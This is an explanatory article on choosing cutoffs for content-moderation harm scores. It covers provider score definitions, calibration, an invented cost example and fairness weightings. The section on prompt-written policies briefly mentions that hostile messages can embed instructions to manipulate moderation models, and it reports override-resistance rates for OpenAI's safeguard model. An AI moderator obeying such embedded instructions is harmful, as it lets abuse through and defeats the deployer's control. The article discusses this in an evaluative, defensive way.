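# Setting cutoffs on harm scores when wrongful blocking and missed harm fall on different people

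## What does a harm score measure, and what does a cutoff do?

Content moderation means deciding which messages may appear on a website, in an app or in a chatbot conversation. Services with many users first check messages with a classifier, a program that gives each message a score for one kind of harm, such as hate or threats. This harm score usually runs from 0 to 1. Whoever runs the service picks a cutoff, often called a threshold, and the software acts on every message whose score reaches it. Lowering the cutoff blocks more harmful messages but also more harmless ones.

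Any cutoff produces both wrongful blocks (false positives), which are actions against harmless messages, and misses (false negatives), which are harmful messages that get through. A better classifier can reduce both, but with a given classifier, moving the cutoff trades one for the other. A wrongful block hurts the person who wrote the message, while a miss usually hurts someone else.

### One comment, step by step

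Coral's *Toxic Comments* describes an older version of the company's comment software for news sites. The software first sent a reader's comment to Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores toxicity. With the cutoff at 0.8, a comment that scored 0.6 appeared on the page. If a comment scored above 0.8, the software warned the reader and let them rewrite it. The software posted the second version unless it still scored too high, in which case it kept the comment off the page and put it in a queue, where a moderator saw the score and accepted or rejected the comment.

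Five parties are involved. The speaker is the reader who typed the comment, the target is the person or group it is about, and the other readers are the audience. Jigsaw is the provider, the organisation that builds the classifier, and the news site is the deployer, which runs the classifier on its own users' comments. The deployer picks the cutoff on a scale the provider built, and the speaker and the target choose neither the cutoff nor the scale.

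A cutoff can trigger actions other than blocking. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers who use the company's free classifier, lists filtering content, sending a request for review and intervening with accounts that submit flagged material. It also advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block. In *Take the Power Back* (2026), Luther, Heuer and colleagues asked 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech what tools they wanted on Instagram. One option let users choose whether the app removes detected hate speech, blurs it, hides it behind a warning or moves it to a folder for later. The choice of action changes how much harm each error does. Blurring a post that readers can still click to see harms a wrongly flagged speaker less than deleting it would, but it also protects the target less when the flag is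 correct.

Some systems add a second cutoff to decide whether a human should review a message. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tests a design in which a small second model estimates the probability that the classifier's verdict is correct. If the estimate reaches the cutoff, the verdict stands. Otherwise the message goes to a reviewer. The classifier can also return "inconclusive" because the evidence is thin, which calls for a senior reviewer, or because the policy does not cover the case, which calls for rewriting the policy.

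### How likely, and how bad

The probability that a message is harmful is different from its severity, which is how bad the content would be if it is harmful. Suppose a journalist receives two comments. "Your column is lazy rubbish" is almost certainly rude, and gets a probability of 0.95 for insult. "I know what time you leave the office" is probably from a colleague arranging a drink, but there is one chance in ten that it is a threat. A cutoff of 0.5 on probability blocks the insult and passes the possible threat, even though the possible threat has the higher severity.

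Google offers developers two routes to its Gemini models, which handle this problem differently. On the simpler route, according to Google's *Safety settings*, the filter rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and blocks on that rating alone. Google illustrates the limits of this with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might get the higher probability, although a reader might well find the second more severe.

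The other route is Google's cloud platform, which gives every response a probability score and a separate severity score for each category of harm, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and are sorted into the same four levels. Developers who write their own code can block by probability alone or by both scores, while the platform's point-and-click console offers only probability. When both scores are used, the documented rule is to block a response if either level is high enough.

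Google's own sample output shows that whether a response is blocked can depend on which scores the filter uses. One response received a hate speech probability of 0.11, which counts as negligible, and a severity of 0.28, which counts as low. At the strictest setting, blocking by probability alone would let this response past the hate filter, and blocking by both would stop it. In another sample, the developer instructs the model to be as mean as possible and asks for disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The strictest setting blocks the answer as harassment, with a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31, although its only target is the universe.

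A score's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Amazon's cloud service returns a "severity score" in steps of 0.2, which AWS's *Score definitions* defines as how strongly the content matches the description of a category such as hate or insults. That is neither the model's certainty nor quite the damage the content would do. OpenAI's score is the model's confidence that a message contains content in the category. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes Perspective's score as reflecting the perceived impact of a text on a conversation, and defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave. A deployer who keeps a cutoff of 0.8 when moving from one of these services to another is therefore applying a different rule.

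A high score also doesn't determine whether a message breaks the deployer's rules. In OpenAI's guide, a single frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence. The frame does depict violence, but each site decides whether to block war films.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score that claims to be a probability can be checked against what happens. Collect all the messages that scored about 0.7 and have people label them. If 70% turn out to be harmful, the score is calibrated at that point. Researchers often sum this up as expected calibration error. They sort verdicts into bins by the model's confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

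ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, N is the total, conf(b) is the average confidence in the bin and acc(b) is the share of its verdicts that were right.

Discrimination, or ranking quality, is how well a classifier ranks harmful messages above harmless ones, regardless of the cutoff. A common measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all possible cutoffs and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. One classifier can rank some harms much better than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an AUPRC of 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Part of that gap may come from the test set, since AUPRC tends to be lower for rarer harms. Even so, a deployer who uses one cutoff for every category should expect very different errors from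 each.

A classifier can rank well and still do badly at a given cutoff. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared a dozen or so guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether messages to or from an AI system are safe. On one set of AI responses, the smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma reached an AUPRC, which summarizes performance across all cutoffs, of 0.91. At a cutoff of 0.5, its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful responses caught with the share of blocks that were justified, was only 0.26. Many harmful responses probably scored above the harmless ones but below 0.5. Lowering the cutoff may therefore help a deployer more than replacing the model.

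Calibration can also be corrected without improving anything else. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested a set of language models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public tests. The six general-purpose models in the main comparison were all overconfident. Hu corrected each by dividing the log-odds of its score by a constant, a method called temperature scaling. This reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but did not change any verdicts or the ranking.

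That result depends on the cutoff being 0.5, because dividing the log-odds can move a score across other values but never across the midpoint. With Hu's fitted constants, a raw score of 0.95 becomes about 0.75 for one model (OLMo-2-7B) and about 0.58 for another (Llama-3.1-8B). Under a cutoff of 0.8, the system would block that message before the correction and pass it afterwards. This matters to anyone who has tuned a cutoff by hand. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, Kivlichan promised scores that track the probability of a violation more accurately and stay more consistent across future models, but OpenAI's guide says that custom policies based on the scores may need recalibration as the company upgrades the model.

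A well-calibrated model can still make an unacceptable number of errors. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu formally ranked, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama missed only 8% but flagged 85% of the harmless ones. Llama wrongly flagged a sentence about how freeing it was to come out to one's parents, while OLMo passed the statement that "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". These are small open models. OpenAI's newer gpt-5.4-mini did far better overall, wrongly flagging 10% of harmless items and missing 19% of harmful ones, but those rates would still produce many mistakes at scale. Hu gives no error rates by dialect or social group, so we can't tell from these figures whose harmless messages the models flagged most.

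Having people review a model's least confident verdicts helps to the extent that the model's errors are among them. When Hu set aside the least confident half of the verdicts, the error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8% for Google's Gemma-2-9B, but it was still 25% for OLMo. Few platforms could afford to have people read half of all content anyway.

Adjusting a cutoff is useful only if the scores are spread out. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict gave 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, so moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 changes almost none of its decisions. When Na allowed the model to block only 1% of harmless content, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. Na's own guard, which gives a score without writing out reasoning, had a calibration error of 4.3%, and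 its scores were spread out enough to make adjusting the cutoff useful.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A platform receives 10,500 messages in a day, of which 10,000 are harmless and 500 are abusive. Speakers of the standard variety of the language write 9,000 of the harmless messages, and speakers of a minority dialect write the other 1,000. The abusive messages are aimed at a third group. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the system blocks, and the miss rate is the share of harmful messages that get through.

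| | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks, standard variety (of 9,000) | 180 (2%) | 45 (0.5%) |
| Wrongful blocks, minority dialect (of 1,000) | 60 (6%) | 20 (2%) |
| Misses (of 500) | 100 (20%) | 250 (50%) |

At a cutoff of 0.5, the platform blocks 640 messages, of which 400 are abusive and 240 are harmless. More than a third of its blocks are wrongful, even though the false-positive rate over all speakers is only 2.4%, because harmless messages outnumber abusive ones by twenty to one.

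Raising the cutoff to 0.8 lets through 175 more harmless messages (135 in the standard variety and 40 in the dialect) and 150 more abusive ones. The third group receives all 150 abusive messages and gains nothing from the harmless ones getting through.

Whether the change is fairer to dialect speakers depends on the measure. The gap between the two false-positive rates narrows from 4 percentage points to 1.5, but the ratio between them grows from 3 to 4, so an auditor who compares groups by ratio would record a deterioration. An individual dialect speaker is better off, since the chance that a harmless message is blocked drops from about one in 17 to one in 50. But dialect speakers write only a tenth of the harmless messages, and their share of the wrongful blocks rises from 25% to 31%.

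In the example, speakers and targets are separate groups, but in real communities they overlap. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, defines over-moderation as systematically classing harmless content as hateful, and under-moderation as systematically classing hateful content as harmless. The same people can suffer both. Luther and colleagues point to research in which automated systems let through hate against marginalized groups while removing counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate, and slurs that members of a group have reclaimed.

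Suppose the 500 abusive messages are aimed at the dialect speakers. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the number of their harmless messages that are blocked from 60 to 20, but increases the number of abusive messages they receive from 100 to 250. A report that listed only false-positive rates would show an improvement.

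## Who sets the cutoff in practice, and on what basis?

The platform in that example knew its error rates at both cutoffs. A real deployer has to measure them, because Google, Microsoft and OpenAI don't state them in the guides to their filters. A deployer also starts from other people's choices. Annotators, who label the examples that a classifier learns from, decide which messages count as harmful. The provider turns those labels into a scale and usually sets a default, which the deployer keeps or changes.

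### What annotators and providers settle first

Jigsaw's published definition requires a toxic comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, points out that the instructions to annotators required only one of the two. A rude joke that would drive nobody away doesn't meet the published definition, but annotators could still label it "toxic". A news site that chose its cutoff based on the definition may therefore block more than it meant to.

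The number itself is also easy to misread. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Bias*, describe Perspective's toxicity score as the estimated probability that people perceive a comment as toxic. But Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues note, and few comment sections look like that. Suppose a score of 0.8 really does mean an 80% chance on the balanced set, which is odds of 4 to 1. On a site where one comment in 20 is toxic, the odds fall to 4 to 19, or a chance of about 17%. (This assumes that the site's toxic comments resemble those in Jigsaw's set.)

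Microsoft's filter, Azure AI Content Safety, grades severity from 0 to 7. For hate, Microsoft's *Harm categories* defines level 2 as covering positive or protective statements about identity groups, level 3 as covering prejudice and stereotypes, and level 4 as covering insults and slurs meant to hurt people because of their group. Most deployers will see these levels only in pairs, as safe, low, medium and high, and "low" combines levels 2 and 3. A deployer who blocks everything from "low" upward will therefore block some statements defending identity groups along with the prejudice. The speaker would call that a wrongful block, but the filter has worked correctly by Microsoft's definitions.

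Providers can also shift the boundary by changing the mix of training examples. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made its guard model more permissive, so that it labelled some borderline messages safe instead of unsafe. The team used this effect to create a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the deployer's policy. It split the training data in half, trained a strict and a loose model on each half, and used each pair to label the other half. It labelled a message "controversial" when the two models disagreed.

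### Defaults, and how far deployers can move them

Coral set a default cutoff of 0.8 in its older comment software and did not explain the choice in its documentation. A news site could change the cutoff. It could also work with Jigsaw on a version of the scoring model trained on the site's own comment history, which would have given the site some influence over the scores.

Nogara and colleagues report that researchers who used Perspective usually chose a cutoff between 0.5 and 0.7, and they give 0.7 as Perspective's recommended cutoff. They tested 0.7 on 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and on machine translations of those tweets into English. At that cutoff, a platform would remove about ten times as many of the German originals as of the translations. Translation can soften swearing, but Italian tweets kept nearly the same scores after translation into English, so most of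 the gap probably comes from how Perspective scores German. A site that used 0.7 for both languages would have applied a much stricter rule to its German users.

Azure blocks text from medium severity upward and images from low severity upward, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*. Microsoft lets deployers switch the filter off for many of the models it sells. For OpenAI's models on Azure, any customer can choose to block from low, medium or high severity upward, but customers need Microsoft's approval to have no filter or one that labels content without blocking it. Microsoft has also chosen to send responses unfiltered, with an error message for the deployer's software, when the filter fails or takes too long, so an outage produces missed harm rather than wrongful blocks.

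Microsoft's newer guide to these settings describes them backwards. It calls "low" the least restrictive setting and "high" the most restrictive, but "low" blocks everything from low severity upward, while "high" blocks only the worst content. A deployer who relied on those descriptions would move the cutoff the wrong way.

Deployers who use Azure's filter through another company may get that company's default cutoff instead. LangWatch, whose software checks the inputs and outputs of AI applications, treats content as unsafe at severity 1 or higher by default. On the full scale, that would flag Microsoft's example of level 1 text, which says that "Black people should not be killed by police or mistreated" because of their skin color. If the service groups the levels in pairs, the sentence scores 0 and passes, but positive statements at level 2 still count as unsafe.

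Google lets developers set the cutoffs on Gemini's adjustable filters, which cover categories including harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. These filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google cites "the model's inherent safety" as the reason and advises developers to change the settings only if their application consistently needs it. Developers can block content whose probability of being harmful is rated at least low, medium or high, but they can't remove the protections against core harms such as content that endangers children.

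Setting the filter to "block none" is different from turning it off. With "block none", according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, the developer still receives a rating for each message and can apply a separate rule to it. With the filter off, the developer receives no ratings. The model's training then determines which requests it declines, and the deployer has no data showing whose messages a stricter cutoff would have blocked.

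OpenAI's moderation endpoint gives developers a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category, but OpenAI doesn't publish the score at which a flag switches on. *Policy Over Purpose*, an audit of how moderation models treat reclaimed slurs, makes the same point: "the category schema is visible, but the decision boundary is not" (*Policy Over Purpose* (2026)). In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer asks how to choose a cutoff for each category, and whether 50% for sexual content means pornography or a short skirt. Someone replying asks OpenAI to publish its boundary so that developers can stop guessing. In the war-film example in OpenAI's guide, the flag for violence is on at 0.86, while the flag for graphic violence is off at 0.38. If both categories use the same cutoff, it lies between those scores, but the cutoff may differ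 between categories.

Guard models that deployers run on their own computers vary just as much. ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a message breaks a policy by comparing how likely it is to answer "Yes" or "No" to that question, and uses a cutoff of 0.5. *Policy Over Purpose* notes that WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives only yes-or-no answers and doesn't name the kind of harm. The deployer therefore has no category score to adjust. By contrast, *OpenGuardrails* (2025) presents a system in which each request can have its own cutoff, from 0 to 1, and its own list of harms.

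Qwen3Guard lets the deployer choose between a strict mode, which treats controversial messages as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. Which mode scores better depends heavily on who labelled the test. On ToxicChat, a set of real user requests to a chatbot, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 score of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another set, Aegis, strict mode scored higher, at 91.4 to 76.0. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the model an average of 90.0 over seven English tests of user prompts, but that figure uses the better mode on each test. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival model, PolyGuard. A deployer can't switch modes after seeing the right answers, so 86 is the fairer estimate.

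### Policies written in the prompt

Some newer systems let the deployer write the rule in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two freely downloadable models that take a policy and a message, reason about them in writing and return a verdict. A traditional classifier infers a boundary from thousands of labelled examples instead of reading the policy, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum can write its own definition of cheating to catch posts about it, and revise that definition without retraining the model.

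The wording then helps determine how many posts get flagged. Suppose a forum tells the model to flag posts that demean a religious group, and later changes this to posts that call for harming or excluding the group. More posts will get through, much as they would if the forum had raised a cutoff. But the new rule also changes which kinds of post count. Under it, the model allows a vicious insult but still flags a politely worded proposal to keep the group's children out of public schools, which no cutoff on a single score for insults could achieve.

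How much a policy's wording matters in practice depends on the messages. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on random posts with increasingly detailed versions of a policy. The models flagged fewer posts as the instructions grew, but 95% of posts for gemma4 and 96% for qwen3.5 kept the same verdict throughout. Adding the reasons behind the rules permanently cleared only 1 to 2% of posts. Because most random posts are harmless, even that can be a large share of the posts a model flags. If a model flags 4% of posts, clearing 2% of all posts removes half of its flags.

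Borderline cases are harder. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image moderation under policies where a small clause can change the right answer, and found that even human judges easily made mistakes on images the benchmark had labeled correctly. A deployer who adds an exception for educational images, for example, can't assume that the model or the person checking it will apply the exception reliably.

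OpenAI's own results suggest similar caution. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model classified 46.3% of test items correctly and the smaller one 43.6%. An item counted as correct only if the model got every one of several policies right. With five policies and independent errors, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% on each, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. The company adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than these models.

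Cost is another reason ordinary cutoffs are still used. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers designed to miss very little, and sends only the messages they flag to its internal reasoning model. If a message scores below the classifiers' cutoff, the reasoning model never checks it against the carefully worded policy.

Writing the policy doesn't give the deployer full control either. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) points out that general-purpose models rank their developer's instructions above those of the companies that build on them, so a deployer's rule works only as far as it fits the developer's. The paper also argues that these models are too easy to manipulate to be relied on without further checks. For example, a hostile message can contain its own instructions. In one of OpenAI's tests, the smaller safeguard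 model resisted users' attempts to override its instructions 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it was built from. OpenAI doesn't recommend the safeguard models for the chat setting used in that test, so the rate may be different in moderation.

Many deployers will probably not write their own policies. OpenAI now offers ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, covering subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. Developers can adapt the text, but those who paste it in unchanged are still using a provider's default.

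### What reasons they give

Providers explain little about their defaults. Google gives a reason for leaving its filters off, but Microsoft doesn't explain in its guides why text filtering starts at medium and image filtering at low. OpenAI says that, for its own products, it often launches a new model with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. That makes sense when the harms are unknown, but it wrongly blocks early users more often than later ones.

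Other deployers are usually advised to test their cutoff. Testing it properly requires labelled messages from the deployer's own users, which a small site may not have. Testing is most needed where the provider has done the least training and testing of its own. Microsoft, for example, trained and tested its text filter in eight languages and warns that detection and false-positive rates may vary in others. It tells deployers who see too many errors to review their settings, check whether the filter lacked context and, in some cases, request a custom configuration. A deployer without labelled messages will learn about errors mainly from complaints, and won't hear from users who leave without complaining.

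Contracts and liability give cautious deployers a reason to over-block that is unrelated to how much harm either error does. Google reminds developers who choose looser settings that their apps must still comply with its Prohibited Use Policy, and Microsoft requires some customers to get approval before switching filtering off. Neither company attaches a comparable condition to stricter settings.

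The number of available moderators can affect the choice of cutoff as much as the harm does. In the invented example above, a cutoff of 0.5 catches 640 messages a day and a cutoff of 0.8 catches 315. If a moderator has to read each one and the site can pay for only 350 reviews a day, it will choose 0.8, even though more abuse reaches its targets. Deployers rarely publish this kind of reasoning, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a cutoff reflects a judgment about harm, a staffing budget or a default that nobody changed. Meta, which is both provider and deployer because it builds classifiers for its own platforms, is a partial exception.

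### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 and never charged for it. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its customers included the *New York Times* and Vox Media. It closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced, and the company is offering no direct help with migration. Sites that relied on Perspective need a new classifier and a new cutoff. The safest way to find that cutoff is to score the same labelled comments with both services and compare the errors, which is possible only while Perspective still runs.

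A site's rule could change even if the site never touched its settings, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without letting users stay on an older version or publishing a full record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and others that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of texts for testing whether language models produce toxic language. With the later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark.

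Jigsaw had good reason to update the model, because slurs and coded insults change. But a news site that kept its cutoff at 0.8 could have become much more permissive without anyone there deciding that it should. Its moderators might have noticed a shorter queue and concluded that readers were posting fewer abusive comments.

Researchers relied on Perspective even more heavily. Of the papers that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by use, 83 tested Perspective against other classifiers, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to remove text from the training data of language models and 61 used it to evaluate such models. If Perspective both filtered a model's training data and evaluated the model, the evaluation could miss errors made in the filtering. To classify text from its scores, researchers often picked a cutoff such as 0.7 and didn't report it. Much of the field came to use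 one company's definition of toxicity as its standard, with a cutoff that few people justified.

Better cutoffs would not always have helped. In a study of tweets by members of the US Congress, which Hartmann and colleagues also cite, no cutoff on Perspective's scores gave an F1 above 0.33 against human judgments of political incivility. Researchers were using toxicity scores to measure incivility, which is a different thing.

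Jigsaw published guidance on cutoffs, training data and tests of Perspective's biases. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness is why critics could document so many faults, so the number of documented faults doesn't show that Perspective was worse than its competitors. They see some of the same risks in the alternatives. OpenAI's endpoint is also free and closed, and the name that developers normally request, "omni-moderation-latest", can point to a new model at any time. OpenAI also lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, so a developer who uses it can at least record which model a cutoff was tested on. Deployers who write their policies in the prompt have to record the wording as well as the model, and Hartmann and colleagues find that people track versions of prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of Perspective.

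## How can a cutoff be calculated when different people pay for its errors?

If a classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities, a short formula gives the cutoff with the lowest expected loss once the deployer has decided how bad each kind of error is. That decision is hard because wrongful blocks harm speakers while missed harm falls on targets, and data on error rates cannot settle how to weigh one group's losses against the other's.

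### The formula

Take a message with probability p of being harmful. If the system blocks it, there is a chance of 1 − p that the block is wrongful, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block, where C_block is the cost of one wrongful block. If the system lets the message through, the expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of one miss. Blocking is the cheaper choice when:

(1 − p) × C_block < p × C_miss

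Rearranging this gives the cutoff:

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

The cutoff is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, 1/5 (0.2) if a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful block, and 4/5 (0.8) if a wrongful block is four times as bad as a miss. The cutoff depends only on the ratio, so the deployer doesn't need to put a monetary value on either error.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general form of this rule and notes that a cost can also be wasted time or the severity of an illness. It can also make sense to act on something that is probably false. For example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost much more than annoying a customer.

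The harm from an error can also vary from case to case, as it does with card payments of different sizes. In moderation, it varies with the severity of the content. If missing a threat does 20 times as much harm as a wrongful block, the cutoff for threats is 1/21, or just under 0.05, and the system should stop the journalist's message from the earlier example, which had a one in ten chance of being a threat. Google's cloud filter blocks when either probability or severity is high enough, but this rule multiplies the two, so a message that is almost certainly rude could pass if the rudeness is trivial.

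The formula assigns zero loss to correct decisions. If their loss isn't zero, C_block and C_miss should each measure how much worse the error is than the correct decision on the same message. Elkan warns that people often make the mistake of measuring losses from different baselines. Suppose a site counts each abusive message it misses as a loss of 1 for the target and each one it stops as a gain of 1. This counts the same harm twice. If a wrongful block is also a loss of 1, the site will calculate a cutoff of 1/3 instead of 1/2.

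The calculation changes if a milder action, such as blurring a message, is available. Suppose deleting a harmless message and leaving up an abusive one each carry a loss of 4. Blurring carries a loss of 1 either way, because it is a small nuisance if the message is harmless and leaves a small amount of harm if it is abusive. The policy with the lowest expected loss is to leave up messages that score below 0.25, blur those between 0.25 and 0.75, and delete those above 0.75. For a message at 0.5, blurring has an expected loss of 1, compared with 2 for either deleting it or leaving it up.

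### What an existing cutoff implies

The formula also works in reverse. Any cutoff on a calibrated score implies a ratio between the harm of a wrongful block and the harm of a miss, even if the deployer never considered one. A cutoff of 0.8 makes sense only if a wrongful block is four times as bad as a miss, and a cutoff of 0.7 only if it is about 2.3 times as bad.

But the cutoff may not imply the ratio it appears to. In the earlier Perspective example, a comment that scored 0.8 had only about a 17% chance of being toxic on a site where one comment in 20 is toxic. A site that blocks at 0.8 is then treating a miss as almost five times as bad as a wrongful block, though its staff might think they are being lenient. If they consider the two errors equally bad, they should block at 0.95. Elkan proves a general version of this correction for any share of toxic comments.

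*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) notes that miscalibration can also, in effect, give two groups different cutoffs without anyone choosing them. Suppose that 80% of messages scored 0.8 are harmful among speakers of a language's standard variety, but only 60% are among speakers of a minority dialect. Using a single cutoff of 0.8 then means treating a wrongful block as four times as bad as a miss for the first group and 1.5 times as bad for the second.

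*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) studies which fixed cutoffs minimise a decision-maker's regret in such cases. Elkan advises finding the cutoff by trial. Some classifiers give probabilities that are too extreme but still rank cases well. For these, a deployer can try several cutoffs on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

### Costs in the invented example

The invented platform can do this because it knows how many errors it makes at each cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces wrongful blocks from 240 to 65 a day and increases misses from 100 to 250. The table gives the total harm from these errors under three sets of weights.

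| How the errors count | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.8 | Cheaper cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error counts once | 340 | 315 | 0.8 |
| Misses count double | 440 | 565 | 0.5 |
| Misses count double, and wrongful blocks of dialect speakers count five times | 680 | 645 | 0.8 |

With the same classifier and messages, changing the weights on errors switches the better cutoff twice. If all wrongful blocks count equally, 0.5 becomes better once a miss counts more than about 1.17 times as much as a wrongful block. If misses count double, 0.8 becomes better again once wrongfully blocking a dialect speaker counts a little over four times as much as wrongfully blocking anyone else. Someone who thinks the right weight for dialect speakers is between three and six therefore has no clear choice of cutoff.

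The top row differs from the formula, which gives a cutoff of 0.5 when the two errors are weighted equally, because this platform's scores are slightly miscalibrated. Of the 325 messages that scored between the two cutoffs, 150 (46%) were abusive. With calibrated scores, at least half would have been. A platform that applied the formula without checking labelled messages would have picked the worse of the two cutoffs by its own weighting of the errors.

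### Where the weights could come from

Under the principle of **least total harm**, the deployer should add up the harm to everyone and choose the cutoff with the smallest total. Wrongly blocking a dialect speaker counts for more only if it does more harm, for example because the speaker has fewer other places to be heard. The cost formula fits this principle if its inputs include the harm to everyone. A company that enters only its own costs, such as complaints and lost advertising, will minimise its own losses, which may be quite different from the total harm.

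The main objection to adding up harms is that the total ignores who bears them. Many small annoyances to speakers can outweigh a few devastating messages to one person, who gets nothing in return. Weighting devastating messages very heavily helps, but harm may also build up, so that the tenth abusive message in a day hurts more than the first. The formula treats each message separately, so it would not account for this buildup unless the deployer also tracked how much abuse each person receives.

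**Priority to the worst off** means counting a loss for more when it falls on someone who is already badly off, even if the loss itself is no larger. This could justify the fivefold weight for dialect speakers, but the deployer has to apply it to targets too, because an advocate who gives extra weight to only one disadvantaged group can get almost any result. If the targets are just as disadvantaged and the misses in the bottom row of the table also count five times as much, the totals become 1,480 at a cutoff of 0.5 and 2,645 at 0.8, so 0.5 is clearly better.

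If the dialect speakers are also the targets of the abuse, moving the cutoff to 0.8 spares them 40 wrongful blocks but exposes them to 150 more abusive messages. This is better for them only if they would rather receive 3.75 abusive messages than have one harmless message blocked. The deployer could ask them which they prefer, although the members who post most may not be the ones who receive the most abuse.

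Priority doesn't specify how large the extra weight should be, and in the example, choosing four rather than five changes the result. Group membership is also a rough guide to how badly off a particular person is, and platforms often don't know which group a person belongs to.

**Equal error rates.** A deployer might instead require that harmless messages face the same risk of being blocked whoever wrote them, which is one of several formal definitions of fairness. Neither cutoff achieves this in the example, but using 0.5 for the standard variety and 0.8 for the dialect would give both groups a false-positive rate of 2%. The platform would wrongly block 200 messages instead of 240, but it would also let through more abuse written in the dialect.

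However, the platform could equalize the rates by wrongly blocking 360 more messages in the standard variety, which would match the dialect speakers' 6% without helping any of them. Equalizing rates among speakers also ignores the people targeted by harmful messages. *Fairness in machine learning*, which argues against equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness, makes a similar point about pretrial detention. Failing to detain a dangerous defendant puts other people at risk, and comparing defendants with each other can't settle the moral question of how to weigh those people's claims against the defendants'.

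**Rights that limit trade-offs.** Some losses may be unjustifiable however large the total benefit. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021), a legal study of how platforms make and enforce their rules, traces this idea in American thinking about free speech. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that weighing a right against other interests amounts to denying it, and the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely summed up First Amendment law as holding "that false-positives are not to be tolerated". Taken literally, Ely's principle would push the cutoff close to 1 or rule out automatic blocking.

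The timing of a block also matters. Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, distinguish preventing speech before it happens from punishing it afterwards, and say that prevention operates as censorship. On this view, a filter that stops a message before anyone sees it operates as censorship even if it makes few mistakes. This is a reason to publish first and review later, at least where a short exposure does little harm.

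The main problem with treating speech as a right that always wins is that targets can claim rights as well. In practice, rights on both sides set limits within which a deployer can minimise the harm from errors. Suppose the platform must not block more than 3% of any group's harmless messages or let through more than a quarter of the abuse. The first limit rules out a cutoff of 0.5 and the second rules out 0.8. If those are the only two cutoffs available, the platform has to improve its classifier, pay for more human review or choose an action that does less damage when it is wrong.

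### Can a provider leave the judgment to others?

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar problem since the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) notes that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argues that this decision depends on "how serious a mistake would be". For example, we should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

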